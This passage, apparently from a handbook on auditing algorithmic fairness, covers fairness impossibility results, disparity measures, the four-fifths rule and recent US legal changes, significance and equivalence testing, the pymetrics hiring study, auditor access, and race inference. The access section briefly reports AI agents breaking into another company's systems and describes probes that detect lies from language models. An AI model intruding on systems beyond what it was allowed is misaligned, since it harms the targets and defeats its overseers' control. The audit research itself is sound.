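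This does not make the gap harmless, or explain all of it. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge. The imbalance was also large at a cut-off score of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica cut-off that some critics thought was too low.

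Both sides' arguments needed better outcome data than were available. A judge wants to know about new crimes, but the records show arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as law-abiding probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates and all the measures that use outcomes will be inaccurate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found a processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes precision, which depends on how common reoffending is in the data, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

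### Replies to the impossibility results

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few auditors would insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and precision to each differ between groups by up to five percentage points. They found many combinations that meet all three conditions when base rates differ by less than 20 points. Even with the 30-point gap in the hiring example, a tool can meet all three if it is accurate enough. With precision of 0.95 in group A and 0.90 in group B, and a true positive rate of 0.8 in both, the false positive rates would be about 4% and 2%.

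Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections that met the conditions without losing precision. For a Ukrainian maths exam, where the rates for rural and urban pupils were about 12 points apart, they found such selections at every size they reported from 5% to 90% of pupils. For a German exam with an 18-point gap, they found none. Their search used the true outcomes to pick people, so it shows that a suitable selection exists, but a developer might not be able to train a model that finds it. The result is also consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. An auditor can work out how approximate by putting the system's own rates into the formula.

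Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show what can be gained from accuracy. For yes-or-no outcomes and a model that is calibrated overall, the weighted violations of calibration and of equal treatment by outcome add up to a fixed total:

total = mean squared error × (group A's share of the positives − its share of the negatives)

In the hiring example with equal error rates, group A makes up 71% of qualified applicants and 38% of unqualified applicants, a gap of 0.33. Overall, 81% of selected applicants and 11% of rejected applicants are qualified. Using these rates as each applicant's predicted chance of being qualified gives a mean squared error of 0.115. Multiplying this by the gap gives a total of 0.038. Since the error rates are equal, all of it comes from differences between the groups in how likely selected and rejected applicants are to be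 qualified. The difference among selected applicants, which is unequal precision, contributes 0.017. The other 0.021 arises because 18% of rejected applicants from group A are qualified, compared with 5% from group B.

A developer who equalises one measure between groups without improving accuracy only moves the violation to another measure. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness corrections to the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another and raise the total. However, auditors should not use the total alone as a metric, because violations in opposite directions cancel out.

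Other solutions treat the groups differently on purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 brings its false positive rate to 26.9%, level with the first group's, but two people with the same score can then get different decisions. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider cases in which people change their behaviour in response to the stakes, such as the size of a fine. An institution could first equalise error rates and then adjust the stakes for each group until both behave alike, which would make the base rates equal and remove the conflict. The same decision might then carry a larger fine for one group than for the other, which a court seems very unlikely to accept where the groups are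 races.

Hedden replies that most of the measures were never requirements of fairness. In a simple version of his coin-flip argument, half the people in one room hold coins with a 90% chance of heads and the other half hold coins with a 10% chance. In another room the chances are 60% and 40%. An algorithm that reads each coin's chance correctly and predicts the more likely side is as good as any predictor can be, and nobody would call it biased against either room. Heads come up half the time in both rooms, yet the rate of false predictions of heads is 10% in the first and 40% in the second. Hedden concludes that of the eleven criteria, only calibration could be necessary for fairness.

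The example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. However, Hedden is judging predictions rather than the decisions people base on them, and he accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of bias. Calibration alone is also a weak test. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that ordinary training can produce it as a by-product, so a vendor may be able to report it without having done anything about fairness. The health-care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs still predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

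Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, because whenever the groups' data differ, some further comparison will show a disparity. They count any such difference as unfairness, even one an auditor might think harmless, so the theorem is mainly a warning against treating a passed checklist as a certificate. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) traces the whole problem to judging a single decision point in isolation. An auditor who applied his approach to COMPAS might ask why a risk score should determine who stays in jail before trial. That question can matter more than the choice between error rates and precision, but an auditor still needs a measure if the system stays in use.

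### Ratios, differences and odds ratios

After choosing which rates to compare, the auditor has to choose how to compare them. A ratio divides one group's rate by the other's, and a difference subtracts one from the other. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, where the odds for a rate r are r ÷ (1 − r). These measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
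|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, group A | 10% | 90% |
| Selection rate, group B | 5% | 75% |
| Ratio, B ÷ A | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Difference, A − B | 5 points | 15 points |
| Odds ratio, A to B | 2.1 | 3.0 |

System 1 is worse by the ratio, because its applicants from group B are half as likely to get a place as those from group A. System 2 is worse by the other two measures. For every 1,000 applicants from group B, the disparity deprives 50 people of a place under System 1 and 150 under System 2.

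The ratio also leads to a different conclusion if the auditor counts rejections. Under System 2, group B is 2.5 times as likely to be rejected as group A, while under System 1 the two groups' rejection rates are almost the same (95% and 90%). The size of the difference stays the same, and the odds ratio inverts. But odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. For false positives in the COMPAS data, the odds ratio is about 2.65, although Black defendants were only 1.9 times as likely to be wrongly rated higher risk. ProPublica's statistical model, which adjusts for other factors, has an odds ratio of about 1.6 for Black compared with white defendants. ProPublica converted this to probabilities for the model's baseline defendant and reported a 45% higher likelihood of a higher-risk score.

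Ratios can also grow as an error becomes rarer. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, fewer people were false positives, but the ratio of the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants rose from about two to about three. An auditor should publish both groups' rates and the numbers used to calculate them, so that readers can make their own comparisons.

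Combining several measures into one number can also hide disparities. The average odds difference, which *FairBalance* (2021) describes as a common way of reporting equalised odds, averages the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. If one gap is +20 points and the other is −20, the average is zero, so the auditor needs to report the gaps separately.

### How to choose

The best starting point is what the decision does to people. If it punishes them, the worst error is usually a false positive, so the auditor should compare false positive rates. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which everyone rated high risk gets a longer sentence. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is then the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating added 12 months, the gap in COMPAS would make sentences for Black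 defendants who didn't reoffend about 2.6 months longer, on average, than those for white defendants who didn't reoffend.

If the decision offers help, such as tutoring for pupils at risk of failing, the main harm is missing someone who needs it. The auditor should then compare false negative rates between groups, which tests for equal opportunity. The same risk score may need different measures in different uses. A probation service that uses it to offer support should worry about people who needed support but scored low, while a court that uses it to set bail should worry about people with undeserved high scores.

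When places are limited, the auditor should test the system using the actual number of places. Precision is the share of places that go to people who qualify, and comparing true positive rates shows which group's qualified members miss out more often. Both measures can be misleading if they are calculated at a cut-off that nobody uses. Bell and colleagues found that selecting fewer people tends to raise precision, which makes it easier to meet several fairness conditions at once.

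Next, the auditor should consider how far to trust the outcome data. In the hiring example, eight of the group B applicants selected were recorded as unqualified. If four of them could in fact do the job, precision for group B rises from 0.67 to 0.83 and the false positive rate falls from 10% to about 5%, but the selection rate stays at 24%. When the records are this doubtful, the auditor should give more weight to selection rates, conditional disparity and paired tests, even though none of them measures whether the tool picks the right people. When the records are good, the auditor should use them, because they are the best evidence about the tool's mistakes.

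The law may settle part of the choice. US disparate-impact analysis starts from selection rates, with the four-fifths rule as a rough guide. EU equality law has no fixed measure, and under a draft European standard on bias, providers would choose a measure and justify it. An auditor has to report whatever the law requires, but can add another measure if the required one does not capture the main harm. The law also limits what the auditor can recommend. Separate cut-offs for each group may be the easiest way to equalise error rates, but they make the decision depend explicitly on group membership, which may be unlawful discrimination.

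## Setting the unit of analysis, the threshold and the sample size

After choosing a disparity measure, an auditor must still decide which cases to count together, what value to treat as a problem, and how many cases are enough. These decisions can reverse the result. One vendor's hiring software passed the four-fifths rule when researchers combined all its recommendations, but failed it in many individual jobs.

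### The four-fifths rule

A panel of 32 professionals drew up the 80% test in 1971 for California's fair employment agency. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The figure is a convention, and courts have questioned it as arbitrary since the 1980s. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on only a few people.

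Failing the rule also does not make a hiring tool unlawful. In a disparate-impact claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. An impact ratio helps only with this step. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact liability in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

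### US law since 2025

The Trump administration has largely abandoned federal enforcement of disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, instructed agencies to stop using it in civil rights cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Federal Trade Commission has since abandoned such cases too, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

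The most far-reaching document is a June 2026 Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office argues that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so liability for disparities alone pushes employers to balance their hires by race. It would presume that hiring criteria are job-related and reserve liability for irrational or arbitrary ones, though it would still accept statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. Former agency leaders reply that the Supreme Court has enforced disparate impact for many years without finding a constitutional conflict. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence signed by only one justice.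 The opinion guides federal agencies, but courts don't have to follow it.

Agencies have been removing their copies of the Guidelines one at a time. The federal government's personnel office removed its references to them on 31 July 2026, a change that NT Lakis expects to have little effect on private employers (*OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs' *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed the copy that applied to federal contractors on 26 October. That change left the EEOC's copy in place, as Satterwhite noted when the Labor Department proposed it. The EEOC planned to complete its own rescission in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, and has sent it to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

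These changes leave the statute in place. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, and that a growing number of states and cities apply their own standards or require bias audits of hiring tools. Employers may also lose the accepted method that the Guidelines gave them for proving that a selection procedure was job-related. So an auditor working for a US employer still needs the impact ratio, although a federal agency is now unlikely to act on it.

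### Practical and statistical significance

The impact ratio measures practical significance, meaning whether a gap is large enough to matter. It does not reveal whether chance could explain the gap. For that, US auditors commonly use the pooled two-proportion z-test:

z = (s_A − s_B) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

s_A and s_B are the groups' selection rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator estimates how much the gap would typically vary by chance if the tool treated the groups alike. In that case, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so auditors call a result outside that range statistically significant.

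Suppose a tool selects 70% of group A and 50% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.71. With 100 people in each group, the pooled selection rate p is 0.6 and z is 0.2 ÷ 0.069, or about 2.9. With 20 people in each group, z is only about 1.3. The ratio fails the four-fifths rule both times, but chance could plausibly explain the second result.

The opposite can happen with large samples. If a tool selects 50% of 100,000 people in one group and 49% of 100,000 in another, z is about 4.5. The gap is almost certainly real, but the ratio is 0.98 and few people would call it adverse impact.

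### How pooling hides a disparity

Both calculations depend on which applicants the auditor puts together. The table shows two jobs with 100 applicants from each group.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 against B | 2.9 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 against A | 2.9 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

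Each job has a significant disparity, but the two disparities run in opposite directions and cancel out when the jobs are combined. Conditional demographic disparity would not catch the problem. It compares people within each job, giving +0.21 for the first and −0.21 for the second, but then averages these results to zero. The auditor therefore has to report the jobs separately.

The unit of analysis matters most for vendors that serve many employers. An applicant rejected for a finance job gains nothing if the same vendor's software favours applicants of their race for warehouse work, to adapt an example from Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026).

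### Four million applications to one vendor

The best evidence on this point comes from data supplied by pymetrics, the hiring software company that drew objections when it funded an audit and marketed it as independent. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company could not edit or veto the research.

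Applicants to these positions played online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues treat the others as rejected, because employers were unlikely to consider them further.

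Researchers at pymetrics had already published selection rates for all applications combined and found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny under US standards. Bommasani and colleagues reached the same result when they pooled the data. They then tested each position separately and counted it as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled ratio | Overall ratio in the paper's table | Positions tested | Adverse impact | After correction for many tests |
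|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.839 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 0.870 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.916 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.962 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The 10.6% figure represents 82 of the 772 positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and only about 40% of applicants had done so.

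The two sets of ratios differ because one is based on pooled rates and the other is almost certainly an average of ratios that the researchers calculated for each position. Dividing the pooled rate for Black applicants by the pooled rate for White applicants gives 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, rather than 0.839. White applicants had the highest pooled rate, so a ratio of pooled rates would be exactly 1 for them, but the table lists 0.962. An average would be lower because the White ratio was below 1 in any position where another group did best, and no position could offset this with a ratio above 1. The same difference appears in the two-job example, where each group has ratios of 0.71 and 1, which average 0.86, while the pooled ratio is 1.

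The pooled data also show that a significance test can add little when samples are very large. With more than 100,000 Black and 400,000 White applicants, the z-statistic for the pooled difference is above 30. Chance cannot explain the gap of nearly six percentage points, but the gap comfortably passes the four-fifths rule.

In the earlier audit that pymetrics funded, researchers inspected seven models and found, reassuringly, that the company constrained them to avoid adverse impact during training. Bommasani and colleagues studied the outcomes of 555 models after employers started using them. The two findings are compatible because a model can satisfy the rule on the people its developer uses for testing but fail it on the people who later apply for a particular job.

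Positions with adverse impact received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. For Asian applicants, the figures were 14.7% and 18.5%. Stanford HAI published a summary by the researchers that gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper these are shares of applications. If the models in those positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected one, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

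These results establish at most the first step of a disparate-impact claim. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance, so an employer might still be able to justify a model. But analyzing each position separately is sound, because the Guidelines call for records on each job and a plaintiff has to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, which is impossible from a total for 156 employers. Official guidance on New York City's hiring law does not address the difference between pooled and position-level ratios.

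An auditor could also use the person as the unit of analysis. Of those who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, only about 3% would have been rejected by all four. Bommasani and colleagues made the comparison more exact by using each position's own rejection rate, and still found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. They did not find this excess in data from an earlier experiment by other researchers, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms.

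The likely reason is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so similar models repeatedly scored the same data. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52. But in a more realistic simulation, people had to apply to 25 positions before the chance of getting no recommendation fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Applicants could still face these repeated rejections even if every position had an impact ratio of 1.

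### Correcting for many tests

Testing hundreds of positions creates false alarms. If 772 positions all treated two groups alike, about 19 would still show a significant gap against one particular group, since 2.5% of results fall in each tail.

The four-fifths method can also raise false alarms because it compares each group with whichever group happened to do best. If a tool treats four equally large groups identically, there is still about a 20% chance that at least one will fall behind the best-performing group by a statistically significant margin, before the auditor applies the 0.8 threshold. An auditor can avoid this by fixing the comparison group in advance or by using a test designed for several groups.

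Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to account for the number of positions tested. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups were treated alike. The auditor ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with a limit of 0.05 × k ÷ m. The auditor then reports the result with the largest p-value within its limit, and every result with a smaller p-value. The table gives an invented example with five jobs.

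| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The auditor would report four jobs without a correction and three with Benjamini–Hochberg. The stricter Bonferroni correction sets the threshold at 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 for every job, so the auditor would report only the first. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually more useful for a search through hundreds of positions, because with 772 positions Bonferroni would require a z of about 4 in each, and the auditor would miss many real disparities.

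The correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Hispanic applicants from 46 to about 6. For Black applicants, the number fell from 136 to 82, so the main finding does not depend on the correction.

Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on who is using the results. A regulator that scans a vendor's whole portfolio should do so. A rejected applicant who challenges one job at one employer has a single hypothesis, so the number of other clients the vendor has should not weaken the case. Bommasani and colleagues say that their uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. In either case, the auditor should fix the list of tests beforehand, because an auditee could otherwise make a correction stricter by adding unnecessary comparisons.

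### Confidence intervals and sample size

A confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, gives more information than a verdict of significant or not significant. For selection rates of 70% and 50%, the 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.57 to 0.90 with 100 people per group, and from about 0.42 to 1.21 with 20 per group.

Even with the larger sample, therefore, the z-test shows only that the true ratio is unlikely to be 1, not that it is below 0.8. To put the whole interval below 0.8 with the same rates, the auditor would need roughly 430 people per group. The test usually does not support a statement that a tool "violates the four-fifths rule by a statistically significant margin".

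Small samples also miss real problems. If two groups' true selection rates are 70% and 50%, an audit with 20 people per group has about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. The sample size needed for an 80% chance rises quickly as the gap narrows or selection becomes rarer.

| True selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0.71 | about 95 |
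| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | about 390 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | about 6,750 |

A minimum of 30 applicants, as in the pymetrics study, excludes the most unstable ratios but does not guarantee an informative test. If 30 applicants are split evenly between two groups and the tool selects about 60% overall, their selection rates must differ by about 35 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. A position with so few applicants may therefore have a serious disparity even when the result is not significant.

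For very small groups, the z-test becomes unreliable, and auditors should use an alternative such as Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways to distribute the same number of selections between the groups. They can also check how many decisions would have to change to alter the outcome. If a tool selects 14 of 20 people from group A and 10 of 20 from group B, selecting two more from group B raises the ratio from 0.71 to 0.86. Some federal courts have used this kind of check to judge whether a disparity is stable.

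Intersecting groups, such as Black women, are smaller still, and an auditor who skips them can repeat the pooling error. The two-job table shows how if Job 1 is read as women, Job 2 as men, group A as White people and group B as Black people. The tool then selects White and Black people at equal rates, and women and men at equal rates, but it selects 50% of Black women and 70% of White women.

Small samples give an auditor reason to pool data, but pooling can hide disparities. Combining several years of data for the same job and model is usually safer than combining different jobs, provided that neither the model nor the applicants have changed much. When an auditor has to combine groups, the report should still show each group's counts, with intervals wide enough to discourage readers from ranking the groups.

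### Who bears the burden of uncertainty

The z-test assumes that the tool treats the groups alike unless the data show otherwise. When there are too few data to reject this assumption, the auditee passes. An employer with 20 applicants per group is therefore much less likely to fail than one with 2,000, even if their tools are equally biased, and neither has a reason to collect more data.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the disparity is unacceptable (for instance, that the impact ratio is 0.8 or lower). The auditor passes the tool only if the data rule this out, which means the lower end of a 90% confidence interval has to be above 0.8. This is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 5% level. Drug regulators use the same logic for generic medicines, whose manufacturers generally have to show that the amount reaching the blood is between 80% and 125% of the original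 drug's. The table applies both tests to invented results.

| Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | Difference shown? | Ratio above 0.8 shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.71 | No | No |
| 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 | Yes | No |
| 60 of 100 | 57 of 100 | 0.95 | No | No |
| 120 of 200 | 114 of 200 | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 49,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |

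In the first and third rows, the auditor has found neither a disparity nor acceptable similarity. An auditor who relied on the z-test alone would probably report both as passes.

The right test depends on the claim. In a Title VII lawsuit, the person alleging discrimination has to prove a disparity, so a test for a difference fits. The Office of Legal Counsel would place still more of the uncertainty on that person, by siding with the employer if it is reasonably debatable whether an alternative would cost more or work less well. But a vendor that advertises an audit as proof of fairness is the one making the claim, so it should have to support it with an equivalence test.

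Equivalence testing is difficult for small employers because it requires many applicants. Even if a tool treats two groups identically and selects half of each, the auditor needs about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the ratio of their selection rates exceeds 0.8. If the tool selects 5% of each group, the auditor needs about 4,700 per group. Many jobs will never attract that many applicants, so a rule that banned every tool without proof of similarity would ban some fair ones. An auditor should be able to report that the evidence is inconclusive, and whoever commissions or requires the audit should decide beforehand what happens in that case, such as a repeat audit once more people have applied.

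## Obtaining the data and access the metric needs

An auditor can compute a metric only from records that exist and that somebody will hand over. If the data is missing or withheld, the auditor has to collect it independently, estimate it or choose another metric.

### Six ways to collect evidence

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) describes six methods for regulators. The table gives an example metric that each could support.

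| Method | What the auditor does | Example of a metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the source code or a plain-English description of it | None directly, but it shows what the system optimises | Harm rarely appears in a single line of code |
| User survey | Asks users about their experience | Share of teenagers who recall seeing self-harm content | People misremember or say what they think they should |
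| Scraping audit | Writes a program that collects what a website displays | Share of search results containing a term | A small change to the site can break the program |
| API audit | Requests data through the platform's interface for programs (API) | Number of posts matching a term | The interface may not offer the right data |
| Sock-puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users | Share of harmful videos among those recommended to a simulated 13-year-old | Simulated users only approximate real ones |
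| Crowd-sourced audit | Collects what real volunteers see | Difference between the job adverts that men and women see | Tools may miss what people see on their phones |

Sock-puppet audits are a form of behavioural audit, in which the auditor feeds a system controlled inputs and analyses the outputs. The auditor can change one detail of a profile, such as age, while keeping the rest the same. This can show that a platform responds to age, but not how many real children see the resulting videos. Crowd-sourced audits come closer to measuring this exposure, but only for people like the volunteers.

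The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that reading code reveals much more than interviewing the engineers would. That is probably right for large platforms, but less so for small programs. In one of the Institute's examples, computer scientists who read the code of DNA-matching software found an undisclosed function that discarded data and could include people whose DNA did not match.

A hiring tool or a risk score has no public feed to scrape, so the auditor usually depends on what the auditee shares.

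| Access to | What the auditor sees | Metrics it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The system's answer for each input | Selection rates, impact ratios and paired tests, plus error rates if the true outcomes are known |
| Scores | The number behind each decision | Calibration, and results at other cut-offs |
| Model internals | The values a model computes on the way to an answer | Tests of whether a reported answer is genuine |
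| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Each group's share of the examples, and errors in the labels |
| Deployment logs | What happened in real use | Selection rates for actual applicants to each job, and how often staff overruled the tool |

Deeper access to the model does not replace the other kinds of access. An auditor who can inspect every internal value of the model but has no deployment logs can't compute last year's impact ratio.

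### How much access is enough

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use this case in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* to show that auditors' powers remain unsettled, and they try to measure which powers matter most.

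The researchers varied three resources: how far the auditor can see into a model, how many queries it can make, and how much computing power it has. A small neural network, called a probe, served as the auditor. The researchers trained it to produce the audit result from whatever information they allowed it. They measured computing power by the number of parameters in the probe. They then tested many combinations of the three resources on three tasks.

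| | Fairness gap | Altered evidence | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | Is a chatbot's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
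| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

More data and computing power improved estimates of the fairness gap the most. A larger probe reduced the average absolute error of the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

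Access mattered most for detecting altered evidence. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random altered answer as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With only yes-or-no answers, probes stayed at about 0.5 regardless of data or computing power. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the internal layer closest to the output added 0.06, and the layer closest to the input added another 0.05. The average still reached only about 0.69, so an auditor with full access could miss many altered answers.

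The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the developer substituted an input on which the model was similarly confident. When the researchers tried a cruder substitution, the raw score alone was enough to detect it nearly perfectly.

For detecting lies, most of the benefit of greater access came from a single internal layer. Probes trained on only the text and word probabilities of 3,000 replies scored 0.90, while probes given one internal layer scored 0.92 with 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000. But the probes mostly learned to detect the kind of lie they were trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on new kinds.

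The first two tasks used synthetic data and tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the figures may not carry over to a real hiring tool. The charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, so typical errors would be larger. The researchers trained the fairness probes on more than a thousand other models whose true gaps they knew, and a real auditor would not have such a set of models.

The finding about computing power is the least likely to apply to real audits. An auditor can estimate this gap by subtracting one group's average from the other's, which takes almost no computing power. The number of queries would still matter. If a tool selects about half of each group, an estimate from 50 queries per group will be off by about 8 percentage points on average, and reducing that to 2 points takes about 800 queries per group.

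### Estimating disparities from partial data

An auditee may offer totals, a small sample or a file with columns removed. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits with such data. They trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict which of 221,702 low-income people in New York State had public health insurance. They audited each model with complete data, then again with data limited in these ways.

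Auditors can calculate the usual error rates from each group's counts of correct and incorrect predictions alone. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such counts to examine the Dutch childcare benefits algorithm, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

An organisation can protect people's privacy by adding random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy. In samples of more than 5,000 people, the metrics remained reliable even when the noise changed each count by about 20 on average. With 1,000 people, they remained reliable only up to an average change of about 2. But an auditor who has only counts can't examine subgroups that the auditee has not already separated, or investigate why a disparity arises.

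Individual records allow that, but they can mislead an auditor in several ways:

- **Small samples.** When the true gap in selection rates was 7 points, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed a gap in the wrong direction. For samples of 500, it was 25%.
- **Missing columns.** These do no harm if the file already contains the model's decisions. If the auditor has to run the model on the records, losing even two or three of the least important columns made the insurance results unreliable. When the true disparity was large, missing columns made it look smaller.
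- **Gaps in one group's records.** The researchers deleted 1% of the disadvantaged group's values in the five most important columns. Only 72% of the estimates then fell within the range that complete data had given.
- **Synthetic records.** Some organisations share artificial records that imitate the real ones. All four methods that the researchers tried understated disparities, and one, PrivBayes, suggested equal treatment whatever the true gap was.

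An auditor who has records but no decisions and can't query the model can also train a copy of it. This worked about as well as having the decisions, but the auditor had to know the type of model and its settings. It also required far more data, about 160% more in the reoffending case.

Zaccour and colleagues created their high-disparity cases by moving 95% of the people with a positive prediction into the disadvantaged group. The exact error rates therefore matter less than the warning about synthetic data, which also understated moderate disparities. The simulations assumed that the auditor knew everyone's race, which is often untrue.

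### When nobody recorded the trait

The simplest solution is to ask people, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Most applicants in the pymetrics data had not reported their race, and missing answers are a problem in New York's hiring audits too. Sometimes an auditor can match people to another source that records race, such as a voter register. Otherwise, the usual method in the United States is to infer race from surname and address, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG):

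P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) ÷ (the sum of this product over all groups)

Suppose half the people with a given surname are Black and half are White. If 2 in 10,000 Black people and 1 in 10,000 White people live in a certain neighbourhood, someone there with that surname has a (0.5 × 2) ÷ (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 67% chance of being Black. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true, since relatives often live near each other. A newer version also uses first names.

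In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested that version on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They assigned each voter the most likely racial label. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% were Black, and 65% of all Black voters were labelled Black. They then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same postcode area.

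| Race data | Black–White gap in monthly premium |
|---|---|
| Self-reported | $2.66 |
| Inferred, if only the mixing of groups mattered | $1.71 |
| Inferred, with the actual premiums | $3.42 |

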